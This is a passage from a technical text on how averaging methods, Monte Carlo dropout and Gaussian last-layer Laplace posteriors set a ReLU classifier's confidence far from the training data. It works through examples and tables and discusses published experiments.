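There are also rules between the two. Razafindralambo and colleagues study averages of order r,

pᵢ ∝ (Σₘ πₘpₘᵢʳ)^(1/r),

where r = 1 averages probabilities and the limit r = 0 averages logits. Their guarantee about the log probability of the true class holds for every r from 0 to 1. With ensembles of ten, the best r was about 0.3 to 0.5 for skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews and 1.4 for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes.

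For any positive r, each pₘᵢʳ still tends to 1 or 0 along a ray, so the limit is vᵢ^(1/r) divided by the sum of these terms. This is the formula for temperature after averaging, with r in place of T. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give a limiting confidence of 0.94 at r = 0.5 and 0.73 at r = 1.4. Even at r = 0.1, the ensemble eventually favours A, the majority's class, although B still leads at α = 1. The slopes alone determine the winner only at r = 0, where a single steep member can make the ensemble certain of B.

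## Dropout masks as ReLU subnetworks

A network trained with dropout can make predictions by averaging either probabilities or logits. Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities from many masks, so its confidence far from the data can approach a limit below 1. The usual shortcut keeps every unit and scales down the weights, which gives a single ReLU network whose confidence tends to 1. In a small example below, the same weights give a limiting confidence of 0.656 with Monte Carlo dropout and 1 with the shortcut.

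### Each mask leaves a smaller network

Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that the mask keeps and a 0 for each unit that it drops. With this mask, layer k computes

hₖ = Dₖ max(0, Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

A dropped unit sends zero to the next layer whatever the input, so we can delete the unit and its weights without changing the output. That leaves an ordinary ReLU network with fewer units. Its prediction becomes one-hot along a ray whenever one class's logit has the largest slope.

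Let κ be the probability of keeping a unit. If n units can drop out, a mask that keeps m of them has probability κᵐ(1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. There are finitely many masks, so the result for weighted votes applies, with these probabilities as weights. The exact Monte Carlo dropout probability of a class therefore tends to the total probability of the masks that vote for it, plus a contribution from any masks with tied slopes.

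### An example with sixteen masks

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, which has four units. In the outer region of some ray, the units contribute 3, 1, −1 and −1 to the slope of the margin in favour of A. Dropout keeps each unit with probability 1/2, so all 16 masks are equally likely. The slope for a mask is the sum of the contributions it keeps.

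| Slope of the margin | Number of masks | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 2 | A |
| 0 | 3 | none |
| −1 | 3 | B |
| −2 | 1 | B |

Nine masks vote for A and four for B. The other three have zero slope, so if there are no biases, they give each class a probability of 0.5 at every distance. The limiting probability of A is

(9 + 3 × 0.5)/16 = 0.656.

A mask's vote depends mostly on whether it keeps the first unit. All eight masks that keep it vote for A, because the other three units can lower the slope by at most 2. Only one of the eight masks that drop it votes for A.

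### Masks that remove the whole slope

Of the three masks with zero slope, two each keep only the unit that contributes 1 and one of the units that contribute −1. Trained weights would rarely cancel exactly like this. The third mask drops all four units, so its slope is zero whatever the weights are. If u units in a layer grow along the ray, a mask drops all of them with probability (1 − κ)ᵘ. At κ = 1/2, this is 1/16 for four units and negligible for a wide layer.

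When a mask removes the whole slope, the biases determine the prediction. If the hidden units have no biases and the output biases favour A by ln 9, the three masks that remove the slope give A a probability of 0.9 at every distance, and the limit becomes 11.7/16, or 0.731. If the output biases favour B by the same amount, the limit is 9.3/16, or 0.581. No output bias can move the limit outside the range from 9/16 to 12/16, because the biases don't change the limiting predictions of the other 13 masks.

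Ulmer and Cinà's condition is that no member's matrix V has a zero entry. The exact average over all masks never meets it, because one of the masks drops a whole layer and leaves V = 0. As with other ensembles, the average converges without that condition.

Masks without a slope are common when dropout also acts on the inputs. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) dropped 20% of the pixels in some of the experiments in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, the paper that introduced dropout. If we scale a single input feature in such a network, masks with a total probability of 0.2 drop that feature, so their predictions don't change. If those masks give A an average probability of 0.5 and all the others give A a probability that approaches 1, the averaged probability of A approaches 0.9.

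### Fixed masks and fresh masks

With more than a few units, there are too many masks to run them all, so Monte Carlo dropout estimates the average from S passes. If the exact average gives a class probability p and every pass is one-hot, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/S), as for the vote share of a deep ensemble. Passes that are not one-hot vary less, so the formula becomes an upper bound. In the 16-mask example with 100 passes, the bound is 0.047 and the true standard error is 0.042.

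The prediction along a ray depends on whether the masks stay the same. Using the same S masks at every point gives an ordinary ensemble of S members, and its prediction converges to the vote share in that sample. If ten masks from the example include seven votes for A, two for B and one with zero slope, the probability of A tends to 0.75 rather than 0.656. Moving farther along the ray does not correct this error, though using more masks would reduce it.

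Redrawing the masks at each point gives an unbiased estimate of the exact average there, but the estimates keep scattering around 0.656 however far out the input is, so a plot along the ray looks jagged. As in a small ensemble, an estimate can also look certain because all the sampled subnetworks happen to predict the same class.

Fixed masks are better for comparing points. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, use dropout to choose which unlabelled examples to label. They keep the same masks across inputs, partly because this removes a source of noise from the comparison. For an older method that scores each input separately, they redraw the masks because the extra noise usually improves its results.

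### Scaling the weights

Most users of dropout do not sample masks at test time. Hinton and colleagues used the "mean network", which contains all the hidden units but halves their outgoing weights, since twice as many units are active as during training. In the example, halving every contribution gives the margin a slope of (3 + 1 − 1 − 1)/2 = 1, so the network's probability for A approaches 1. Without biases, the two methods give A the following probabilities.

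| α | Average over the 16 masks | Scaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.661 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.657 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.656 | 0.99995 |
| limit | 0.656 | 1 |

With one hidden layer, scaling gives exactly the mean of the logits over all masks and hence, as Hinton and colleagues noted, the rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities. With more layers, scaling only approximates this mean. Suppose a second-layer unit receives x from one first-layer unit and −x from another, with x positive. Scaling gives max(0, x/2 − x/2) = 0. Of the four masks on the two first-layer units, the one that keeps only the first gives x and the others give 0, so the mean over masks is x/4. The class whose probability approaches 1 can therefore differ between the scaled network and the exact logit average. The scaled network still gives some class a probability approaching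 1, because it is a ReLU network with fixed weights.

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) tested how well the scaled network approximates the geometric mean of the subnetworks' predictions in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*. They used networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) masks on every test point. They trained 50 networks on each of seven two-class tasks: four pairs of handwritten digits, two pairs of forest types and an artificial problem in the plane. The scaled network and the exact geometric mean had very similar test errors, with no statistically significant difference on any task.

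They also compared the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean, which Monte Carlo dropout estimates. The test errors never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. They concluded that the geometric mean is a suitable replacement, which is reasonable if one only needs the predicted class. But test error does not depend on confidence. In the 16-mask example, both means predict A at every positive α, so they would have the same test error, even though the arithmetic mean tends to 0.656 and the geometric mean to 1.

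Two networks can predict the same class but assign very different probabilities. Dhayalkar (2025), in *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, removed the ReLUs from several networks and compared each full network with the average of 1,000 masks. For a convolutional network on handwritten digits, the two predicted the same class for 99.76% of the images, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities was 2.55 (identical predictions would give 0). Dhayalkar did not scale the full network's weights, which probably accounts for much of the divergence.

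### How the dropout rate changes the vote share

For a wide layer, a normal distribution gives a quick estimate of the vote share. Let wⱼ be unit j's contribution to the slope of the margin, and suppose only this layer has dropout. Over random masks, the slope has mean κΣwⱼ and variance κ(1 − κ)Σwⱼ². Treating it as normal gives a vote share for A of about

Φ(√(κ/(1 − κ)) · Σwⱼ / √(Σwⱼ²)).

In the example, the mean is 1 and the variance is 3, so the estimate is Φ(1/√3), or about 0.72, compared with the exact 0.656. The estimate is too high because a single bell curve does not fit the slopes well. The first unit accounts for three quarters of the variance, so the slopes form one group around 2.5, for masks that keep this unit, and another around −0.5, for masks that drop it.

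The estimate is much better when many units make contributions of similar size. If 60 units contribute 1 and 40 contribute −1, the estimated share at κ = 1/2 is 0.977, which matches the exact value to three decimals. With four times as many units of each kind, the share rises to 0.99997. Widening a layer without changing the balance of its contributions makes almost all the masks agree.

Dropout in several layers complicates the calculation because it makes the terms in the sum depend on one another. *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) proves that wide networks with random weights still approach a Gaussian process under Monte Carlo dropout. The standard central limit theorem does not apply because of this dependence, so the proof uses a different argument. It does not cover trained weights.

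The formula also depends on the dropout rate, 1 − κ. Lowering the rate raises the factor √(κ/(1 − κ)), which moves the estimated share for the class the scaled network favours towards 1. The table below uses the weights of the 16-mask example and changes only the rate.

| Dropout rate | Votes for A | Votes for B | Zero slope | Limiting probability of A | Normal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
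| 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| 0.2 | 0.806 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.833 | 0.876 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.237 | 0.461 | 0.533 | 0.614 |

Raising the dropout rate can therefore make this network look uncertain far from the data. At a rate of 0.8, the limit is close to 0.5 mainly because nearly half of the masks leave the network with no slope, not because of a lack of training data. A higher rate also scatters the predictions for familiar inputs, so it doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar ones easier to recognise.

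*Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the quality of the uncertainty scores hardly changed at rates up to 0.7, for both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. It advises against raising the rate just to create more randomness.

### Why masks agree more than separate networks

Two masks of one network share many of its weights, which makes their predictions more similar even before accounting for the effects of training. Suppose the contributions of a wide last layer vary independently across training runs, with mean zero. Two separately trained networks then have uncorrelated slopes, with opposite signs half the time. For two masks of the same network, the slopes have correlation κ and differ in sign with probability arccos(κ)/π, which is 33% at a dropout rate of 0.5, 20% at 0.2 and 14% at 0.1.

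Training probably makes the masks agree even more. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) argue that predictions become uniform across masks because the masks change at every training step, so each unit has to work with every combination of the others. Members of a deep ensemble don't have this constraint because each trains its own weights.

A calculation by Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, shows how this can happen. Their model has a single output f, the sum of K weights that drop out at random. The expected squared error for a target y is

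E[(f − y)²] = (E[f] − y)² + Var(f),

so training with dropout penalises the spread between masks directly. For a given total, the variance is smallest when all the contributions are equal. In the four-unit example, contributions of 0.5 each have the same total as 3, 1, −1 and −1, and the scaled network has the same slope of 1. But now every mask that keeps at least one unit votes for A, and the limiting probability rises from 0.656 to 15.5/16, or 0.969.

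This penalty applies only at the training inputs. The masks should therefore agree most on rays that pass through the data, and disagree more in directions where training has not evened out the contributions.

Verdoja and Kyrki also find that the output's standard deviation is proportional to its size. With 500 weights, a dropout rate of 0.5 and targets averaging 10, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.45, and their experiments agree closely. An output of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4.5. If a margin behaved like this, the ratio of its mean to its spread would stay the same as it grew, and so would the vote share. The spread in their formula also doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so it cannot measure how much the data leave undetermined.

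Masks also agree more than separate networks in experiments on images. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted the test images on which two networks predicted different classes. Applying masks to a trained network kept its predictions close to the originals, while networks with different random starts disagreed more at the same accuracy. The difference was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks. *Embedded Ensembles* (2022) reports a similar result for a variant of dropout that multiplies units by random numbers close to 1. Each resulting model performed well, but the models were highly correlated.

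Durasov and colleagues reduce this agreement by using a small, fixed set of masks in both training and testing, and controlling how much the masks overlap. They measure the overlap of two masks as the number of units both keep divided by the number at least one keeps. For ordinary dropout this is about κ/(2 − κ), or 0.33 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.82 at a rate of 0.1. On a two-class problem in the plane, four masks with an overlap of 0.83 behaved almost like a single network. With an overlap of 0.05, they behaved much more like a deep ensemble, with more varied predictions away from the training points. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that if the masks are too similar, the method stays near a single solution, as Monte Carlo dropout does.

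Sharing weights also seems to make the members more accurate. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks on handwritten digits, each with its own permanent mask and a resampled training set. The combined networks had a test error of 1.66%, compared with 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. The comparison favours dropout somewhat, because the researchers chose the training settings for the dropout network and reused them for the others.

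### Tests of dropout in extrapolation

Gal and Ghahramani presented Monte Carlo dropout as a way to express uncertainty far from the data. In one test, they trained networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them extrapolate it. The spread between dropout passes grew with distance from the data for ReLU networks but stayed bounded for networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. This growth is expected when ReLU masks have different slopes, but in a classifier it does not guarantee that the passes will predict different classes.

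In newer tests, the spread from dropout did not always grow away from the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15 on noisy points from a curve. They left a gap in the middle of the data and tested both there and a short distance beyond the ends. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both gave less certain predictions in these regions. The spread from dropout was nearly constant everywhere, with 15, 50 or 150 training points. In a two-dimensional version, it was no larger inside a hole in the data, where the network's errors were high.

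These results are compatible with the growth that Gal and Ghahramani saw. If the slopes for a fixed set of masks differ at all, the spread of the predictions must eventually grow in proportion to distance, but it need not start growing at the edge of the data. The tests by Djupskås and colleagues don't go far enough from the data to rule out growth farther out. They do cast doubt on dropout at moderate distances, where a warning would be more useful.

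*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty can fall as extrapolation continues. Its networks predicted the energy of carbon crystals stretched or compressed beyond the range of the training data. The spread of the predictions rose at first, but more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or declined. This happened both with dropout and with networks trained from different random starts or on resampled data, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation. The networks used tanh units, for which the argument from slopes does not hold.

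Kurniawan and colleagues also raised the dropout rate above the original 0.1. This widened the spread for stretched diamond but had little effect on the spread or the error for compressed diamond. At a rate of 0.8, the predicted energy was nearly constant, which suggests that the network could no longer learn.

In experiments by Djupskås and colleagues, training more than one network helped more. When they pooled dropout samples from networks with different random starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much as it did for the Bayesian methods. The match was closer still when they used dropout only for prediction. In a classifier, the limiting probability after pooling is the average of the networks' vote shares. If the masks of one network give A a share of 0.97 and those of another give it 0.10, the pooled limit is 0.535, although almost all the masks within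 each network agree.

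## Gaussian posteriors over the last layer

Each draw from a Gaussian last-layer posterior is a ReLU classifier, so the averaged confidence far from the training data tends to a vote share, as it does for ensembles and dropout. With two classes, a short formula gives that share. If the Gaussian has some spread in every direction, the limit is below 1 on every ray, but it can be too close to 1 for the difference to matter in practice.

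### A normal distribution of slopes

With two classes, one score is enough, the margin in favour of class A. The softmax then reduces to the logistic function of that margin, logistic(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The margin is wᵀφ(x), where the features φ(x) are the outputs of the last hidden layer and w is the vector of final-layer weights. Kristiadi and colleagues give w a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. At any fixed input x, the margin is a weighted sum of the entries of w, so it is also normal, with mean μᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

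All draws share the hidden layers, so they also share the kinks and enter the outer region at the same point on a ray. Beyond that point the features are

φ(αx) = αu + c,

where u lists how fast each feature grows and c holds the constants. The mean of the margin is αμᵀu + μᵀc, and its variance is (αu + c)ᵀΣ(αu + c). For large α the constants hardly matter, so the mean is close to αμᵀu and the standard deviation is close to α√(uᵀΣu). Both grow in proportion to α, and their ratio settles at

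r = μᵀu / √(uᵀΣu).

The plain trained network uses w = μ. Its margin has the same mean but no spread, so its confidence tends to 1 unless μᵀu is zero.

### The probit approximation

The averaged probability of A is the integral of logistic(t) over this normal distribution, which has no closed form. The usual remedy, the probit approximation, replaces logistic(t) with Φ(√(π/8)·t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The factor √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero, and they never differ by more than 0.018.

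After this replacement the integral is easy. Φ(√(π/8)·t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 8/π falls below t. Averaging it over a margin with mean m and variance v gives the probability that this variable falls below the margin. The difference between two independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so the answer is

Φ(m / √(v + 8/π)).

Converting Φ back into a logistic function gives the form that Kristiadi and colleagues use:

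probability of A ≈ logistic(z), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

A larger variance moves z towards zero but cannot change its sign, so the averaged prediction always favours the same class as the plain network and has the same accuracy (their Proposition 2.2). This is also true of the exact average, because a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. It is not guaranteed for Monte Carlo dropout.

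For example, suppose the slope of the margin has mean 1 and variance 4, and there are no constants.

| α | A, plain network | A, Gaussian average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.651 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.677 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.687 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.689 |
| limit | 1 | 0.690 |

### The two theorems

As α grows, z tends to r/√(π/8), or about 1.6r, so the approximate confidence tends to

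logistic(|μᵀu| / √(π/8 · uᵀΣu)).

Theorem 2.4 turns this into a bound that is the same for every ray. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |μᵀu| is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖. If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance in its narrowest direction, then uᵀΣu is at least λ_min‖u‖². The length of u cancels, which leaves

limiting confidence ≤ logistic(‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ_min)).

The theorem also shows that if the hidden layers have no biases, the confidence approaches its limit from below and never exceeds it. A finite ensemble can overshoot its vote share even without intercepts, as the pair of members with slopes (4, 0) and (0, 1) did. A Gaussian posterior can't overshoot, because if the mean slope is positive, any positive slope s has a higher density than −s. Moving outwards raises the probability of A under slope s by exactly as much as it lowers it under −s, so the density-weighted sum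 of the two rises.

If a network without biases has an averaged confidence of 0.99 at a training point, its averaged confidence is at least 0.99 at every point farther along the same ray. The averaged confidence can be high at a training point and fall farther along the ray only if the network has biases.

Theorem 2.3 extends the result to a Gaussian over all the weights θ. The margin is not linear in θ, so Kristiadi and colleagues replace it with its tangent at the mean weights. Let the margin of the mean network be gᵀx + b in the outer region. Its gradient with respect to θ also grows linearly with α there, so the mean and the standard deviation again grow together. The bound becomes

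logistic(‖g‖ / (s_min(J) · √(π/8 · λ_min))),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to the weights and s_min(J) is its smallest singular value, the least factor by which Jᵀ stretches a vector. The theorem requires at least as many weights as input features. It describes the tangent and not the sampled networks themselves. In a real draw, changing an early layer moves the kinks, and the slopes are products of weights from several layers, so they are no longer normal.

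### The same limit by counting votes

A draw w votes for A if its slope, wᵀu, is positive. This slope is normal with mean μᵀu and variance uᵀΣu, so a fraction Φ(r) of the posterior votes for A. Ties have zero probability as long as uᵀΣu is positive. The argument for finite ensembles took the limit of a finite sum, which does not cover a continuum of members. The dominated convergence theorem fills the gap: because no member's probability exceeds 1, one may take the limit inside the integral. The exact averaged confidence therefore tends to

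Φ(|μᵀu| / √(uᵀΣu)).

This is the same formula, Φ(μ/σ), as in the simple model of random starts, but here the normal distribution of slopes follows from the definition of the posterior instead of being a guess.

For μᵀu = 1 and uᵀΣu = 4, the ratio r is 0.5. The vote share is 0.691 and the probit approximation gives 0.690. They agree closely because Φ(m/√(v + 8/π)) tends to Φ(r), so the only error left in the limit comes from converting Φ back into a logistic function.

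| r | Vote share, Φ(r) | Probit approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9917 |

The approximation underestimates confidence. At r = 3, it implies about six times as much disagreement among the sampled networks as there is. Theorem 2.4 bounds the approximate limit, so the exact confidence can be slightly above the stated bound. The same two inequalities bound the exact average by Φ(‖μ‖/√λ_min).

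For a Gaussian over all layers, the limiting confidence is also the posterior probability of drawing a network that predicts the winning class, apart from any draws with tied slopes. This probability no longer has a simple formula, so one has to estimate it by sampling.

### Some dissent on every ray

Σ is full-rank if no direction has zero variance. Then uᵀΣu is positive whenever u is not zero, so the normal distribution of slopes includes both positive and negative values. Far along every ray on which any feature keeps growing, part of the posterior therefore predicts the opposite class from the majority. Where u is zero, the features stop changing, and the prediction stays at a fixed value below 1.

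A finite ensemble does not guarantee this, since its members may all agree. With a Gaussian posterior, increasing the prior variance also reliably increases disagreement.

The theorem guarantees that dissenting draws exist, but not how many there are. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ_min = 0.01. Then ‖μ‖/√λ_min is 50, and Theorem 2.4 gives an upper bound on the confidence that is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ below 1, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The actual limit depends on the ray. For example, consider a network with two features, where μ = (4, −3), which has length 5, and the two weights are independent with variances 3.99 and 0.01.

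| Feature growth u | Mean slope | Standard deviation | Favoured class | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2.00 | A | 0.977 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2.00 | A | 0.691 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 6.01 | neither | 0.500 |
| (1, 2) | −2 | 2.01 | B | 0.840 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 0.10 | B | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ |

The same posterior is undecided on some rays and practically certain on the last. The theorem still holds there, because some draws disagree with the majority, but fewer than one in 10¹⁹⁷ do.

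In later work on networks with infinitely many features, Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and that Gaussian posteriors can remain overconfident far from the data. They attribute this to the variance of the margin, which grows only like α². If it grew like α³, r would go to zero.

Samples from a posterior can all predict the same class even when part of the posterior predicts another, as can happen with dropout masks. If 99% of the posterior's probability is on weights that predict class A, then 100 draws all predict A with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 20 draws all predict A with probability 82%. With two classes and a Gaussian over only the last layer, the closed formula makes sampling unnecessary. Kristiadi and colleagues drew 100 samples where they had no such formula, and 20 for their Gaussians over all layers.

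### What sets the covariance

The Laplace approximation takes Σ from the prior and the curvature of the loss. With a prior of variance σ₀² on every weight,

Σ = (I/σ₀² + H)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the curvature of the training loss without the penalty on large weights. In a direction where H has eigenvalue h, the posterior variance is

σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²h).

This increases with σ₀², from zero up to 1/h, or without limit if h is zero. Widening the prior after training while keeping μ fixed therefore increases both uᵀΣu and the dissenting share on every ray with a non-zero u. As σ₀² goes to zero, the prediction approaches that of the plain network.

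For two classes, H is the sum over the training points of p(1 − p)φφᵀ, where p is the network's probability for A at that point. Suppose there are 10,000 training points, each with p equal to 0.99 or 0.01, and the squared feature component in some direction averages 1. Then h = 99, and the posterior variance in that direction cannot exceed about 0.01, however wide the prior. Raising σ₀² from 1 to 100 raises the variance only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. In a direction where every training feature has zero component, the same change raises the variance from 1 to 100.

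The spread of a Gaussian posterior over the last layer thus depends directly on the amount of data, unlike the spread between dropout masks. But the relevant data are the features of the training examples, not the inputs themselves. If an input unlike any training example produces features that grow in a direction the training features cover well, nearly all draws from the posterior agree.

The paper's printed formula for a very wide prior mistakenly multiplies the squared length of the features by the largest eigenvalue of H, while the proof leads to dividing by it. With a single feature equal to 1, h = 100 and a margin of 5, the printed bound on z is 0.69, but the true value is 4.99. Under the corrected formula, the average stays confident when data are plentiful, even with an infinitely wide prior.

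A larger prior variance σ₀² lowers confidence on ordinary inputs as well as on those far from the training data, so choosing it involves a compromise. A common method is to choose the value that gives held-out labels the highest probability. Kristiadi and colleagues consider this inadequate for their purpose because held-out examples all lie near the training data. They therefore also look for a value that makes predictions high in entropy on a set of unfamiliar inputs.

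The limiting confidence also depends on the scale of the hidden units. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But the feature is now ten times as large, while the prior on its outgoing weight stays the same. Suppose the slope has mean 2 and all of its variance comes from one feature that is inactive on the training data, so the feature's weight keeps its prior variance of 1. If the feature grows at rate 1, the slope's standard deviation is 1, r is 2, and the limiting confidence is 0.977. After rescaling, the standard deviation is 10, r is 0.2, and the limiting confidence is 0.579.

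*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) studies this problem by fitting Laplace approximations over all the weights of rescaled copies of one small trained image classifier. The copies compute the same function, so any variation in the results must come from the scaling. To remove this variation, the paper brings the weights to a standard scaling before the fit, which takes far less computation than the fit itself. Without such a convention, the limiting confidence depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scaling.

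### The experiments of 2020

Kristiadi and colleagues tested their two-class results on the two classes that the network confused most in each of four image datasets. They fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to each trained network. They tuned the prior variance for low loss on validation images and high entropy on images of uniform noise, with a weight of 0.25 on the entropy. The far-away inputs were 2,000 images of uniform noise with their pixel values multiplied by 100. The mean confidences, in percent, were as follows.

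| Source of the two classes | Plain, test images | Plain, scaled noise | Laplace, test images | Laplace, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| House numbers | 99.4 | 98.8 | 80.7 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 53.5 |

Three of the four limits are close to the ideal 50%. Temperature scaling left the confidence on the noise between 95.9% and 100%. The probability that a noise image had lower confidence than a test image was between 0.936 and 0.998 with the Laplace approximation, compared with at most 0.505 for the plain networks.

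The tuning favored uncertainty on noise, and the test inputs were scaled-up noise, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform on other kinds of rays. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell by about 19 to 28 percentage points. The predicted classes stayed the same, and such networks rarely misclassify digits, so an average confidence of 79.4% on digits is probably too low.

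The theorems cover only two classes, but the paper also tests more than two, with noise multiplied by 2,000. It compares the last-layer method with two Laplace approximations over all the weights. The diagonal version treats the weights as independent, and the Kronecker-factored version keeps some correlations within each layer. The table gives the mean confidence on the scaled noise, in percent.

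| Training data | Plain network | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| House numbers | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer method brought confidence close to the uniform 10%. On handwritten digits, it had almost no effect. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the posterior covariance may have been too small there, because of the architecture or the training procedure. This would match the ray (0, 1) in the two-feature example, where the guarantee holds but is useless. The Kronecker-factored version lowered confidence on the same digits task to 55.6%, so the uncertainty in the earlier layers made a large difference in that case.

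The method also helped on inputs of ordinary size. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, while confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images fell only from 97.1% to 92.8%. Calibration error on those test images fell from 13.1 to 3.6 percentage points, but on digits it hardly changed, from 6.7 to 6.9.

The strongest practical argument for the last-layer version is its speed. It predicted the CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network and 100 or more for the all-layer versions.

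The appendix also tests a Gaussian that has the same variance in every direction and uses no information about the curvature. Confidence far from the data still settles at a constant below 1, but predictions near the data lose their structure. Low confidence far from the data therefore does not show that a posterior reflects where the data are.

### Bayesian last layers since then

Newer methods keep the Gaussian on the last layer but obtain it differently or widen it. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes variational Bayesian last layers, which learn the Gaussian during training and compute the averaged prediction in one pass without sampling. The vote-share formula requires only a normal distribution with fixed features, so it also applies to a two-class version of this method. According to the survey, the last-layer Laplace approximation is limited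 because a Gaussian has a single peak and because the method ignores uncertainty about the features.

Researchers disagree about how much the second weakness matters. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty because they leave out the earlier layers. Their correction uses the gradient of the output with respect to the earlier weights, which measures how much a small change in those weights changes the prediction. They approximate this gradient by a linear function of the features, Aφ(x), and fit the matrix A on the training data. The correction is equivalent to replacing the prior covariance I with I + AᵀA.

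This can only widen the prior, and their Theorem 3.3 proves that the resulting variance is never below that of the standard last layer. For a two-class margin with the same mean, the limiting confidence would therefore be the same or lower on every ray. It would still not be uniform in general, because the corrected features grow linearly with α, like the original ones.

The correction improved on a standard Bayesian last layer in all their experiments. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, the probability of ranking a picture of a house number as more uncertain than a familiar image rose from 0.88 to 0.91. For pictures from CIFAR-100, which are harder to tell apart from the training data, it rose from 0.62 to 0.65. A last-layer Laplace approximation scored 0.84 and 0.55 on the same two tests. With red wines as the familiar data and white wines as the unfamiliar data, the corrected method scored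 0.96 and the standard last layer 0.88. Variational last layers scored 0.95 on the wine task without correcting for earlier layers, so much of the standard last layer's shortfall may come from how it is fitted rather than from treating only the last layer as Bayesian.

By contrast, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) found in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that neither a Gaussian over the last layer nor one over all the weights was consistently better. They used the tangent approximation for both and tested them on nine regression datasets and four image datasets up to the size of ImageNet. Deep ensembles did best on the image tasks where running them was feasible. With a small language model fine-tuned on film reviews, the scores for spotting wrong predictions were 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for all layers, a gap within the variation between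 runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for all layers.

They also support the claim by comparing marginal likelihoods theoretically in very wide, randomly initialised networks. The last layer did worse only when there were far more training points than units per layer, and in their experiments this gap disappeared after training. The theory assumes activations with smooth derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. The image experiments are stronger evidence here, though they concern bounded images and not rays.

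The 2020 digits result fits poorly with the view that the earlier layers add nothing, because the choice of layers changed the answer far from the data from 99.9% to 55.6%. It does not refute Wilson and colleagues, since it comes from one architecture and a different kind of approximation.

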